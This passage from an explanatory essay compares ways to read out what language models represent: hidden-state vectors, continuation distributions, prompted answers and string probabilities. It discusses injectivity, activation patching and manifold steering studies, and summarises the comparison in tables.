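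This is the best evidence that continuations and hidden states can reflect the same structure, but it has two limits. The distances come from a map fitted to belief states, not from the raw vectors. The structure was also missing from the final layer, so the researchers had to join the vectors from all layers to recover it.

### Differences that no output shows

Hidden states can also differ in ways that don't affect the model's predictions. The simplest case is a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Its activation has no effect on the output, but it can differ between the dog and puppy sentences and so change the cosine between their hidden states.

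In a real model, such differences are more often tiny or irrelevant than completely without effect. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under standard assumptions about training, two different inputs almost certainly never produce exactly the same last-token vector. The researchers found no matches in billions of comparisons on six models. They also reconstructed the exact input from the hidden states at all positions in one layer.

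In principle, the last vector identifies the whole text, down to a doubled space or a misspelt word. If every such detail counted as represented, a model would represent everything about its input, and the term would be too broad to be useful. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a stricter test, proposed by Harding, under which a system represents something only if it uses that information to perform a task. By this test, a unit's response represents nothing if the unit has no effect on the rest of the model.

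The paper objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. This is a fair point, because a model may use the kind of bone in one text and ignore it in another. But for a readout of a language model, the task can be as broad as predicting any continuation. A difference between two hidden states then counts if it noticeably affects the probability of some continuation. The cosine doesn't measure this, since it gives weight to every direction in which the vectors differ, whether or not the model uses that direction.

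### Choices that remain without a prompt

Avoiding a prompt removes one choice and leaves several others.

| Choice | What it changes | Does the model have to process the texts again? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer and position | Which vectors to compare | No |
| Centring | Which shared component to ignore | No |
| Distance function | How to combine differences | No |
| Sampling temperature | Which continuations count | Yes |
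| Added full stop | The input | Yes |
| Prompt | The input and the requested task | Yes |

Even routine preparation of vectors involves a judgement about what matters. For example, a researcher who centres vectors by subtracting their mean is deciding that the mean is not part of the representation.

These choices can affect results as much as a new prompt would, so prompt-free methods still involve arbitrary decisions. But these decisions are easier to examine than the choice of prompt. One run of a 32-layer model provides the vectors for every layer, so a researcher can report the results for all of them and show which conclusions hold regardless of layer. Nobody can do this for prompts, because there is no complete list of them and each one makes the model compute something new. Temperature also has a natural setting, 1.0, at which the sample follows the model's own probabilities.

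This advantage disappears if the researcher reports only the settings that agree best with human ratings, because choosing settings this way has much the same effect as choosing a good prompt.

### Causal tests

*Activation patching* can test whether a model uses the structure that a readout shows. A researcher saves part of the hidden state from one text and inserts it while the model processes another. They must first use the readout to predict how the output will change. As a control, they also insert something unrelated, to check that the output doesn't change merely because the insertion disrupted the model.

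In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six open language models. They gave each model long sequences of letters, such as "F Q V F Q", generated by artificial processes with hidden states. The sequences came with no instructions, so the readout was prompt-free. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the model's activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. The researchers then altered the part of the activations that the probe had identified. The model's predictions stayed roughly as accurate as before when they inserted an appropriate belief state, but became much less accurate when they inserted an unrelated one.

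*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) adds a graded version of the test. In a network trained on artificial sequences, completely replacing one belief state with another changed the predictions as the theory required, and partially replacing it produced predictions in between. A similarity readout needs this kind of evidence, because it shows that distance in the hidden states corresponds to the size of the change in the output.

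The shape of the path matters too. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 hidden states for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then drew a second curve through the model's output probabilities and compared distances on the two curves.

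| Task | Along the curve in hidden states | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The entries are correlations with distances along the output curve. For letters and ages, part of the correlation is guaranteed, because distances along any two curves through the same ordered points grow as the points get further apart in the order. The intervention is more convincing. Moving the hidden state along the curve from one day to another made the most probable answer pass through the days in order, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours. Straight-line distance, and probably cosine similarity too, can therefore be a poor measure of how far apart two states are for the model.

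These tests used artificial sequences or small sets of ordered concepts. A test for sentences could mix the puppy sentence's hidden states into the dog sentence's at every position and check whether the dog sentence's continuations become more like the puppy sentence's continuations. It would need the same control as a test of similarity ratings: an equally large change to the hidden states that does not alter the measured similarity.

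The table compares the four readouts on the points that bear on this choice, including whether they can capture one-way relations such as entailment.

| Readout | Access needed | Choices left open | One-way relations | What a person can read | Causal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted answers | Text output | Wording, format, order, task | Yes, by asking | An answer in words | Mixed; some answers depend mainly on states that the question creates |
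| String probabilities | Probabilities of a supplied text | Matching of pairs, correction for length | Limited; the score for one text after another depends on order but doesn't measure entailment | One number per token | Describe the output directly, but not the states behind it |
| Hidden-state vectors | Internal activations | Layer, position, centring, measure | Not with cosine | Unlabelled numbers | Good for belief states and some ordered concepts; untested for sentence similarity |
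| Continuation distributions | Sampling and probabilities of a supplied text | Distance, temperature, length, punctuation | Yes, though the entailment test lacks a convincing explanation | The continuations themselves | Describe the output directly; a link to hidden states exists for artificial sequences |
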